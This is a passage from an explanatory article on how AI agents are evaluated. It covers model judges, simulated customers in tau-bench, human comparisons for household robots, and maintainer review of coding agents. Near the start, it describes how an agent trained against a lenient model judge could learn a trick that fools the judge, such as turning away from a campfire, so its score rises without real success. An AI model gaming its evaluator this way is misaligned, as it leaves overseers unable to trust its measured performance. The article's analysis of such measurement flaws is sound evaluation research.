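In *SIMA 2*, a Gemini model scored the agent's performance in ASKA, where 50 out of 100 was a pass. This judge was a general-purpose model given written instructions rather than special training. It scored a video of each attempt using a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team chose the wording of the instructions by comparing the judge's scores with human preferences between pairs of videos.

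Preferences are a good check on whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but they don't show where the pass mark should be. If people consider two attempts failures, the judge may score them 70 and 55, agree with people about which is better, and still pass both because the pass mark is 55 or lower.

The team used this judge both to train SIMA 2 and to measure its improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 18 of those successes and 8 of the failures. Training rewards all 26 alike. If the eight failures share a trick, such as turning away from a campfire that the agent should have put out, the agent may learn to use it more often. Its score then rises while its real success rate stays the same or falls. Testing with the same judge can't reveal this, because it still accepts those failures as successes.

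Testing on new tasks doesn't solve the problem either. The team also trained SIMA 2 in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds, and its scores improved on most tasks in natural scenes that it hadn't trained on. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but if the judge wrongly gives high scores to some behaviour in city scenes, it could do the same in natural ones.

A demonstration in the game ASKA is more convincing. After SIMA 2 had practised on tasks that Gemini both set and scored, members of the team gave it instructions by hand. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A shelter is hard to fake, but one demonstration doesn't give a success rate. Researchers could estimate one by having people rate a random sample of the final videos. The main comparison between SIMA 2 and people uses human raters and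 programmed checks, so it avoids the problem.

### A language model as the customer

*τ-bench* (2024), usually written tau-bench, tests customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The model receives a written description of what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and any conditions. The agent doesn't see this description, but it has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database.

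The customer model writes an opening message. The agent can reply, ask a question or use a tool, and the two take turns until the conversation ends. A program then judges the agent by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and by searching the agent's messages for any information that the task required.

A later set of tasks, about faulty mobile phones, gives the customer tools as well, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that, even after revisions, some tau-bench tasks are impossible or have no single correct outcome.

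### Putting people in the customer's place

Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated customer with people and left the agent and the scoring program unchanged. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people, who together went through all 165 tasks three times. With people as customers, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

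A gap of 14 points is too large to be chance, though it comes from the models that gave the highest success rates. Four models built specially to imitate users or characters gave success rates below the human one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task description, since the models didn't behave more like people in other ways.

The conversations suggest why most simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares GPT-4o, one of the 31 models, with the human participants.

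| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

These counts are approximate because they come from lists of words and phrases. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once. People complain when the agent makes a mistake, whereas simulated customers tend to politely suggest trying something else.

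Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether the gap depends on the task and the person. They ran each of the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five, 18 in total. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States as customers, it was 45.2%.

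The overall gap is small because larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks that always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of the first difference is a statistical effect, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Rerunning the simulation would probably have raised the score on those tasks too. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on three tasks.

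Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. When the customers were people, they usually caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when it needed to get better at dealing with confused customers.

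Simulated users were a closer substitute for people in an experiment on agents that gather information from several colleagues. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced one simulated colleague with a person in 100 examples. People asked more clarifying questions than the simulated colleague did, but the agent's results with them were similar and slightly better. The setup may explain the difference from tau-bench, since the person only had to supply information from documents and the other colleagues were still simulated.

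Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it scored as successes. They disagreed with the program on about 47% of conversations, roughly as often as two unrelated judges would, although the overall success rates were similar, at 64% for the program and about 68% for the participants. Either could be wrong in a given case, since participants can miss an agent's mistakes and programs can reject valid solutions.

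When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, but it rated the experience much higher. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by more than half of the rating scale.

### Whether the ranking of agents survives

A simulated test could overstate every agent's score by 14 points and still rank the agents correctly. The tau-bench studies can't show whether the ranking is correct, because each study had people talk to only one agent.

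The best evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which 107 people held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants that either tutored them in mathematics or helped them write a document. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then repeated the conversations with GPT-4o as the user and, separately, as the judge. The results show how each substitution affects the rank correlation with people's ratings.

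| User | Judge | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o with a user profile | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o without a profile | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Replacing the user as well as the judge lowered the correlation a little for tutoring and a lot for documents. The user profiles helped considerably. GPT-4o wrote them from the real conversations, noting habits such as message length and how the user gave feedback. This method therefore needs recordings of real people first.

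These correlations cover 27 groups, each combining one of the nine assistants with a level of difficulty or a type of document, so some of the agreement may arise because harder problems lower every assistant's ratings. For documents, people rated the assistants about equally apart from two weak ones, and a simulated test can match those ratings well just by scoring those two lower. The results support using simulation to find clearly worse assistants, but they are weak evidence that it can choose between good ones.

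*Mug* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested two agents that pick out an item on a phone screen from a description, with both simulated and human users. One agent had learned from corrections over several turns, and the other from single instructions. The agent trained on corrections did better with simulated users, by 73.6% to 68.1% in one version of the test, and also with people, by 62.6% to 59.4%. But the human test had only 500 examples, and a gap of 3.2 points is about one standard error if the agents' results are independent, so chance could easily have reversed the order in that test.

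The choice of simulated user can change how agents rank. *MIMESIS* (2026) scores an agent and four further-trained versions of it in eight environments. On the tau-bench tasks, when GPT-5.6 played the user, a version called UserRL+ came first with 19.4% and another, InfoPO, came second with 17.0%. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, InfoPO came first with 26.1% and UserRL+ came third. This reversal could be due to chance if each score comes from the usual 165 tasks. When scores were averaged over all eight environments, the five agents ranked in the same order with both users, so it seems safer to rank agents on many kinds of task than on one.

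### Cost, repeatability and the range of people

Simulated users are much cheaper than human ones. In *SimulatorArena*, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for document creation, while one with the best simulated user cost about $0.10. Conversations with people also took more than 20 minutes each. The savings then let Dou and colleagues test 18 assistants, twice as many as in the human study.

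Researchers can also rerun a simulated test under the same conditions. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues that studies with real users are inherently hard to reproduce, because nobody can hold the users constant. This advantage lasts only while the same model remains available. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the original tau-bench work had used, but it had been withdrawn in October 2025. Replacing the user model can change the results substantially. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on the 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores from different user models are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

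The strongest argument against relying on simulation is that it represents some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. A test with one standard simulated customer would miss these differences. Success rates for younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 46%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

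Better instructions for the simulated user may help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling it to be less polite brought its results closer to those of some groups. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, the simulated user behaved more like a human in some ways, but the simulated success rates moved further from the human ones. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, so newer models may not solve the problem by themselves.

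Simulators can also add variety by drawing on past conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes Snowglobe, a simulator that can extract styles of language from a company's records and reproduce them in about the same proportions. This should make simulated customers more like existing ones, but it can't represent people who gave up on the service or never tried it.

### Correcting simulated sessions with live ones

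Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty. Researchers can go further and use the live sessions to correct the simulated score. They run $N$ simulated sessions, which give a success rate $\bar{S}$. They also pick $n$ other tasks at random and run each one twice, once with a person and once with the simulated user, which gives success rates $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{s}$. The corrected estimate is

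$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{S} - \bar{s})$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, this is the large simulated score plus the gap between people and simulation on the shared tasks. If $\lambda$ is 0, the simulation has no effect.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 76% of 2,000 simulated sessions. On 200 shared tasks, it succeeds 62% of the time with people and 74% with the simulated user. The simulated success rate is 12 points too high, so with $\lambda = 1$ the corrected estimate is $76 - 12$, or 64%.

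Whether this is more precise than the 200 live sessions alone depends on how often the two users lead to the same result on the same task. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right) - \frac{2\lambda c}{n}$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of the live and simulated results and $c$ is their covariance on shared tasks. The best weight is

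$$\lambda = \frac{c}{\sigma_s^2\,(1 + n/N)}$$

The table shows this calculation for two invented cases with the success rates above. The live and simulated sessions have the same result on 168 of the 200 tasks in one case and on 148 in the other.

| | Same result on 84% of tasks | Same result on 74% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, live sessions only | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error with $\lambda = 1$ | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
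| Standard error with the best $\lambda$ | 2.7 points (weight 0.67) | 3.1 points (weight 0.43) |
| Live sessions needed for the same precision | 333 | 240 |

With 74% agreement, applying the full correction is worse than ignoring the simulation, because the gap between live and simulated users varies widely from task to task. Using the best weight still helps, but perhaps not enough to justify the cost. At about $6 per live session and $0.10 per simulated one, the 2,200 simulated sessions cost as much as 37 live ones. They replace 133 live sessions in the first case and 40 in the second.

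The correction applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in the live sample. If everyone in it speaks Standard American English, the estimate may still be far too high for other customers. Researchers also need to measure the gap between simulated and live scores separately for each agent. An agent that handles vague requests well may lose only 3 points when people replace the simulated user, while another loses 15. Using one correction for both could rank them in the wrong order.

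*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2025) and Krsteski and colleagues (2026) on using human data to draw conclusions from synthetic responses. *AgentSociety Challenge* (2025) combined the two kinds of data more simply, in a competition for agents that model web users and recommend products, with 179 entries in one track and 196 in the other. Its organisers found that a mixture of simulated and real test data predicted performance on further real data better than real data alone. However, these agents worked from stored data, without a live user.

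The same formula can correct for a model judge's errors, where $h$ is a person's verdict and $s$ is the model's verdict on the same recording. The two should agree more easily than results from live and simulated customers, because both judges assess the same attempt, whereas the two customers have different conversations. But a weak judge still reduces the need for human ratings only slightly. In the earlier example of the 2020 judge, with 18 errors in each direction, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones is only 0.25. Even with unlimited model verdicts, it would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 6%.

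## Live evaluation of household assistants, robots and software agents

Researchers who test household assistants, physical robots and coding agents often divide the roles of setter, solver and judge differently than DeepMind does. A person may work alongside the agent, or may compare two robots without judging whether either succeeded. Tests of coding agents often have no live setter. These differences affect what the scores mean and how easily researchers can compare them with human scores.

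### Sharing housework with a language model

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models help a person with housework in a simulated home. The person and the model both receive a written task, so nobody plays the setter. A task might be to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants next to each other on a shelf. The person steers an avatar with a keyboard and mouse, and the model controls a robot by choosing skills such as picking up or opening something.

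A language model wrote a program for each task to decide success, whereas writing one for every request was impractical in the Playroom. In the example with the plants, the room has two shelves, and the program accepts either. Only about half of the model's programs were correct at first, but 92% were correct after the researchers gave it a corrected example to work from. People then checked the programs for all the test tasks.

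The researchers recruited 129 people without special expertise. Some did the tasks alone, some worked in pairs with one person controlling the robot, and some had a language model as their partner. The model was either Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters or an 8-billion-parameter version with extra training on these tasks.

| Team | Success rate | Steps taken | Share of the work done by the robot |
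|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | none |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Success rates were similar regardless of who controlled the robot, but a person working with a model took more steps than a person working alone, even though the model did part of the work. With the small model, a person took 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. With the large model, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.4.

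The success rates do not show this because people made up for the models' mistakes. If a model misplaces a cup, its human partner can put it where it belongs, and the task still counts as a success but takes extra steps. When another language model took the person's place, teams succeeded only 73% of the time with the large model and 70% with the small one.

The pair of people is the usual human baseline, with a person in the agent's place. Comparison with a person working alone shows whether the agent's help is worth having, and measured by time, it was not. Someone who would rather do less work than finish early might still want the small model, which took over a quarter of the tasks' parts.

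Two people were the fastest even though 15% of their actions contributed nothing to the task, compared with 13% with the small model, so wasted effort does not explain the difference in speed. Two people divided the work much more evenly. The large model was probably also slow to respond, since the small one chooses actions 8.6 times faster. With a simulated partner, the two models needed almost the same number of steps, but with real people the large one needed 24% more.

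Step counts are comparable only between teams with similar success rates, because a team that gives up early takes few steps. The counts also depend on the models used, which date from 2024, so a current model might save its partner time.

Chang and colleagues also compare people's 93% success rate with 30% for language models without human help, but the conditions were very different. The models in that test had to work out the contents of the house with imperfect vision software and use unreliable robot skills. They reached 73% when they had perfect skills and accurate information about the objects they had found. The researchers had also removed tasks that nobody could solve in six attempts, which raises the human score.

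### Instructing a robot through a web page

*Alexa Arena* (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page where users watch live video from the camera of a robot in Amazon's simulated home and type instructions into a chat. The robot can ask questions or highlight an object to check that it has understood. The page also displays the mission and its intermediate goals, so users decide only how to instruct the robot to achieve them.

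A program measures success by checking whether the objects and the robot have reached preset states. Users then rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. There is no human baseline because nobody took the robot's place.

Ten teams entered agents in a four-week competition. The teams could update their agents during the first three weeks, and in the fourth the agents faced five new missions. The table compares five agents' results from that week with their success on separate tasks with instructions that people had written in advance.

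| Agent | Success with written instructions | Success with live users | Satisfaction with live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauchoAI | 36% | 67% | 4.33 |
| SEAGULL | 31% | 38% | 3.63 |
| EMMA | 31% | 56% | 4.28 |
| ScottyBot | 8% | 58% | 3.63 |
| SlugJARVIS | 4% | 56% | 3.90 |

All five agents did better with live users than with fixed written instructions, although the live missions were more complex. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the conversation, which helps the agent understand the goal and lets the user learn what the agent can't do. For example, a user can rephrase "the red one" if the robot misunderstands it.

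Results on the written instructions also predicted the live ranking poorly. SEAGULL came second on the written test and last with live users, and the rank correlation for the five agents is only 0.3. Five agents are too few for a reliable correlation, and the two tests used different missions. Still, a team relying on the written test would probably have given up on SlugJARVIS, which succeeded in more than half of its live missions.

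User satisfaction doesn't always track task success. Users gave SEAGULL and ScottyBot the same average rating, even though ScottyBot succeeded 20 percentage points more often. SlugJARVIS's success rate on the original missions fell from 67% to 50% between the second and third weeks, while its rating rose slightly, from 4.10 to 4.19. Gao and colleagues report that users preferred robots that gave clear feedback and admitted their limitations, so a robot that explains why it can't open the fridge may be pleasant to work with even though it fails the task.

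### Learning from users' feedback

An agent's success rate may rise over several weeks because the agent has improved or because its users have learned how to work with it. Suhr and Artzi (2023) measured both effects in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*.

The researchers used a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards. A person leads by typing instructions, and the agent follows them. While the agent moves, the leader can press a button to mark its behaviour as good or bad, or stop it when it goes badly wrong. They matched each button press to what the agent had been doing about a fifth of a second earlier, to allow for human reaction time. After each round of games, they retrained the agent to make praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely.

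Other paid workers judged success afterwards by watching a sample of about 800 instructions per round. Stopped instructions counted as failures. Over 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the agent's success rate rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The experiment cost about $16,000, or less than $5 a game.

Suhr and Artzi then retested the first agent alongside the last one to find out how much of the gain came from the users. Software assigned the agents at random, and users did not know which one they had.

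| Agent | When first tested | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last | 82.1% | 83.6% |

The first agent had not changed, so its extra 3.7 points probably came from more skilful users. The fairest estimate of the agent's improvement is the side-by-side difference of 13.2 points.

Users adapted by simplifying their instructions. The share that mentioned several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share that mentioned exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Instructions with several cards are harder to follow, and one mistake can lead to others. DeepMind's researchers noticed a similar shift towards easier requests with weak agents, but here the shift happened while the agent was improving.

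Users also rated whole games more generously than the verdicts on single instructions would suggest. After the last round, users agreed in about 60% of games that the agent had completed everything they asked. Games averaged about 14 instructions. If each succeeded independently 82% of the time, all 14 would succeed in only about 6% of games. Users may have forgotten mistakes, or forgiven those they could correct.

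The study has no human baseline for the follower's job. The researchers had recordings of two people playing, but used them to train the first agent. They could have obtained a baseline with fairly little effort by judging a sample of those recordings under the same rules.

### Comparing two robots on the same task

Physical robots cannot restart from exactly the same state, and laboratories differ in lighting, tables and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) matches conditions only within each comparison, so they do not need to be identical everywhere.

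An evaluator at one of seven universities arranges a scene in front of a robot arm and types an instruction. A central server picks two policies to control the arm, and the evaluator doesn't know which they are. The evaluator runs one, returns the objects as closely as possible to their starting positions, and runs the other. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which policy they preferred, and explains why.

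The evaluator therefore both sets the task and judges the result, but doesn't talk to the robot once it has started. Asking evaluators for an explanation may improve their judgements. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), in which people compare videos of simulated robots, found that requiring written reasons made the verdicts more accurate.

Because both policies get the same instruction, the evaluator cannot give the weaker one an easier task. Evaluators can also choose harder tasks as robots improve without making older policies look better than new ones, as long as old and new policies are compared directly. Preferences can reflect details that success rates miss. For example, evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently.

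To turn preferences into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If two policies have equal ability, each wins half the time. If one policy's ability is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time. Abilities can be estimated from comparisons between many different pairs, so two policies can be ranked even if they were never compared directly.

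The model does not account for task difficulty, although a very easy or very hard task is little help in determining which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it with several hidden levels of difficulty, which they estimated from the preferences. Their ranking from 612 comparisons of seven policies was closer to a reference ranking than the one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. However, the reference ranking came from running all seven policies on the tasks that RoboArena's evaluators had chosen, so it probably favoured RoboArena.

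### What a preference ranking leaves out

A ranking gives the order of the robots but not how often they succeed. Suppose that an evaluator prefers whichever robot completes the task and has no preference if both succeed or both fail. One pair of robots succeeds 95% and 90% of the time, and another pair 10% and 5% (invented figures). In the first pair, only the better robot succeeds in $0.95 \times 0.10$, or 9.5%, of comparisons, and only the worse one in $0.90 \times 0.05$, or 4.5%. These two percentages are the same for the second pair, so in both pairs the better robot wins 68% of the comparisons in which the evaluator has a preference.

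Results from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor to RoboArena, are close to the second case. *RoboColosseum* reports 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Operators hired full-time made up tasks from whatever was at hand. The robots ran five specialised policies and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

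MolmoAct2 had the best relative score of the five specialised policies in all six task categories, such as stacking or opening things. It would score between 58% and 77% against a hypothetical opponent of average ability, counting a tie as half a win. But it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks in each category, and none of the eight systems completed more than 13% in any category.

Nguyen and colleagues could see this because their operators also recorded successes. Their main ranking uses those successes and a different formula:

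$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ succeeds on task } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - \beta_t)}}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the difficulty of the task, which the researchers estimate from the results and the operator's rating on a scale of 1 to 10. A task is probably hard if both robots fail and easy if both succeed, but both cases would count as ties if operators gave only a preference. The robots succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10, so an overall success rate depends heavily on what operators ask for.

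The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against specialised policies. Across 901 comparisons, they made more progress in 394, less in 265 and the same amount in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12 and 11 percentage points more progress than the specialised policies, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. These figures measure progress through a task, so a robot that got further may still have left the task unfinished.

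The rankings were more reliable for some robots than for others. The researchers split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two of the robots, about 85% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both halves. For the third, a cheap single arm, only 59% were, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A study can collect thousands of comparisons in total and still have too few informative ones for a particular robot.

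A ranking also applies only to the kind of test that produced it. On the Franka arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ ranked last among the five specialised policies in the open comparisons, but it ranked first, with an 84% success rate, when the researchers gave every policy 100 demonstrations of each of five fixed tasks. The open comparisons are more relevant to someone who wants a robot to handle unforeseen requests, while the fixed tasks are more relevant to someone who can train it for a few known jobs.

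Simulation can replace some of this work, but the evidence is mixed. *MESA* (2026) reports that success rates in its simulator ranked policies in the same order as RoboArena, except for two in the middle, but the researchers had to retrain the policies on simulated data to get this result. Badithela and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated and real results in six of Toyota's experiments ranged from −0.55 to almost 1. A developer would not know in advance how well simulation would predict real results for their task.

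### People in control of the robot

RoboArena and RoboColosseum have no human baselines, and one would be hard to add because they rank policies by preference. A person could operate the robot remotely and be ranked as another policy, but if they won every comparison, the Bradley–Terry estimate of their ability would be infinite. The ranking would then show that people are better, but not by how much.

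Practical obstacles also make it hard to compare robots with people. Someone who picks up a cup by hand uses fingers and a sense of touch that the robot lacks, so a fair test requires the person to operate the robot. That takes training, and a test with 124 sites would need a trained operator to visit each one.

It is easier to test humans and robots under the same conditions when the tasks are fixed and in one place. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts operated the same robots as the policies, by moving one arm while the robot's arm copied it. The 18 tasks included stacking bowls, inserting a charger and hanging up mugs, with ten attempts at each. The experts succeeded every time. The best of ten policies, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded 12.8% of the time. Its normalised score is also 12.8%, because the human rate is 100%.

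The experts' perfect score shows that the robots can do the tasks, so clumsy hardware doesn't explain the policies' failures. It doesn't show what an ordinary person could do with the same controls, because each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the demonstrations from which the policies learned.

Chen and colleagues also tested people in simulation, on 42 different tasks with virtual-reality controls. Three experts succeeded 76.0% of the time and the best of 30 policies succeeded 8.8% of the time, for a normalised score of 11.6%. The simulated tasks would look about a third harder for robots than the real ones if human performance were ignored, but the gap between robots and people is nearly the same size in both settings. The tasks and the best policies differ between the two, however.

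These evaluations use fixed tasks and nobody talks to the robot, so they are not live. Combining the two approaches seems feasible on a small scale. Evaluators could make up instructions as they do in RoboArena, record success as well as preference, and have a trained operator attempt a random tenth of the tasks.

### Code that passes the tests

A coding agent usually works from text that somebody wrote earlier. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, takes problems from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's solution, one to check whether the problem is gone and one to check whether everything else still works.

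OpenAI points out that the tests may be too strict, because they were written to check one particular fix and may reject another good solution. They can also be too lenient, since code may pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the official code, are best placed to judge an agent's work. Their past decisions are an easy source of data on real tasks. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared proposals by AI agents and people to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the agents' proposals and 65% of the people's, so the agents' rate was 88% of the human rate.

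That ratio is not a fair normalised score, because agents and people worked on different problems and the maintainers could often tell which was which. Among merged proposals, the median time to merge was about two minutes or less for agents and more than two and a half hours for people. Some of the quick approvals may have come from the person who asked the agent for the change, with little review. Bias can also work against agents. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers close proposals because they object to AI-written code in principle, or because the code "looks AI".

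METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a more controlled comparison. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and LeadDev, a site for software managers, reports that the models included GPT-5 and Claude. METR found that the maintainers would not merge about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. They objected to poor code quality, damage elsewhere in the project, and sometimes a failure to fix the problem.

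Maintainers disagree, and a strict one may reject good code. To allow for this, METR mixed in human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which ones these were, and used the share they accepted as the human baseline. METR adjusted for this baseline when it estimated that about half of the passing solutions would not be merged.

The correction matters because human solutions have an advantage under the automatic tests. These solutions are the projects' own fixes, which the tests exist to check, so the human success rate is effectively 100% and dividing by it changes nothing. Human solutions can fail in a blind review, so the correction can change the result there.

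But this baseline is demanding, because it contains only human work that maintainers had already accepted, often after a reviewer had asked for changes. The agents submitted a single version with no chance to revise it. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. People's first drafts would probably do worse than the baseline too.

In a live version of the test, maintainers would send comments to both the agent and human programmers working on the same problems, without knowing which was which. As with the housework, the final success rates might be similar, because a patient reviewer can help correct a poor first attempt. The number of rounds and the maintainer's time would show how much work the agent saved.
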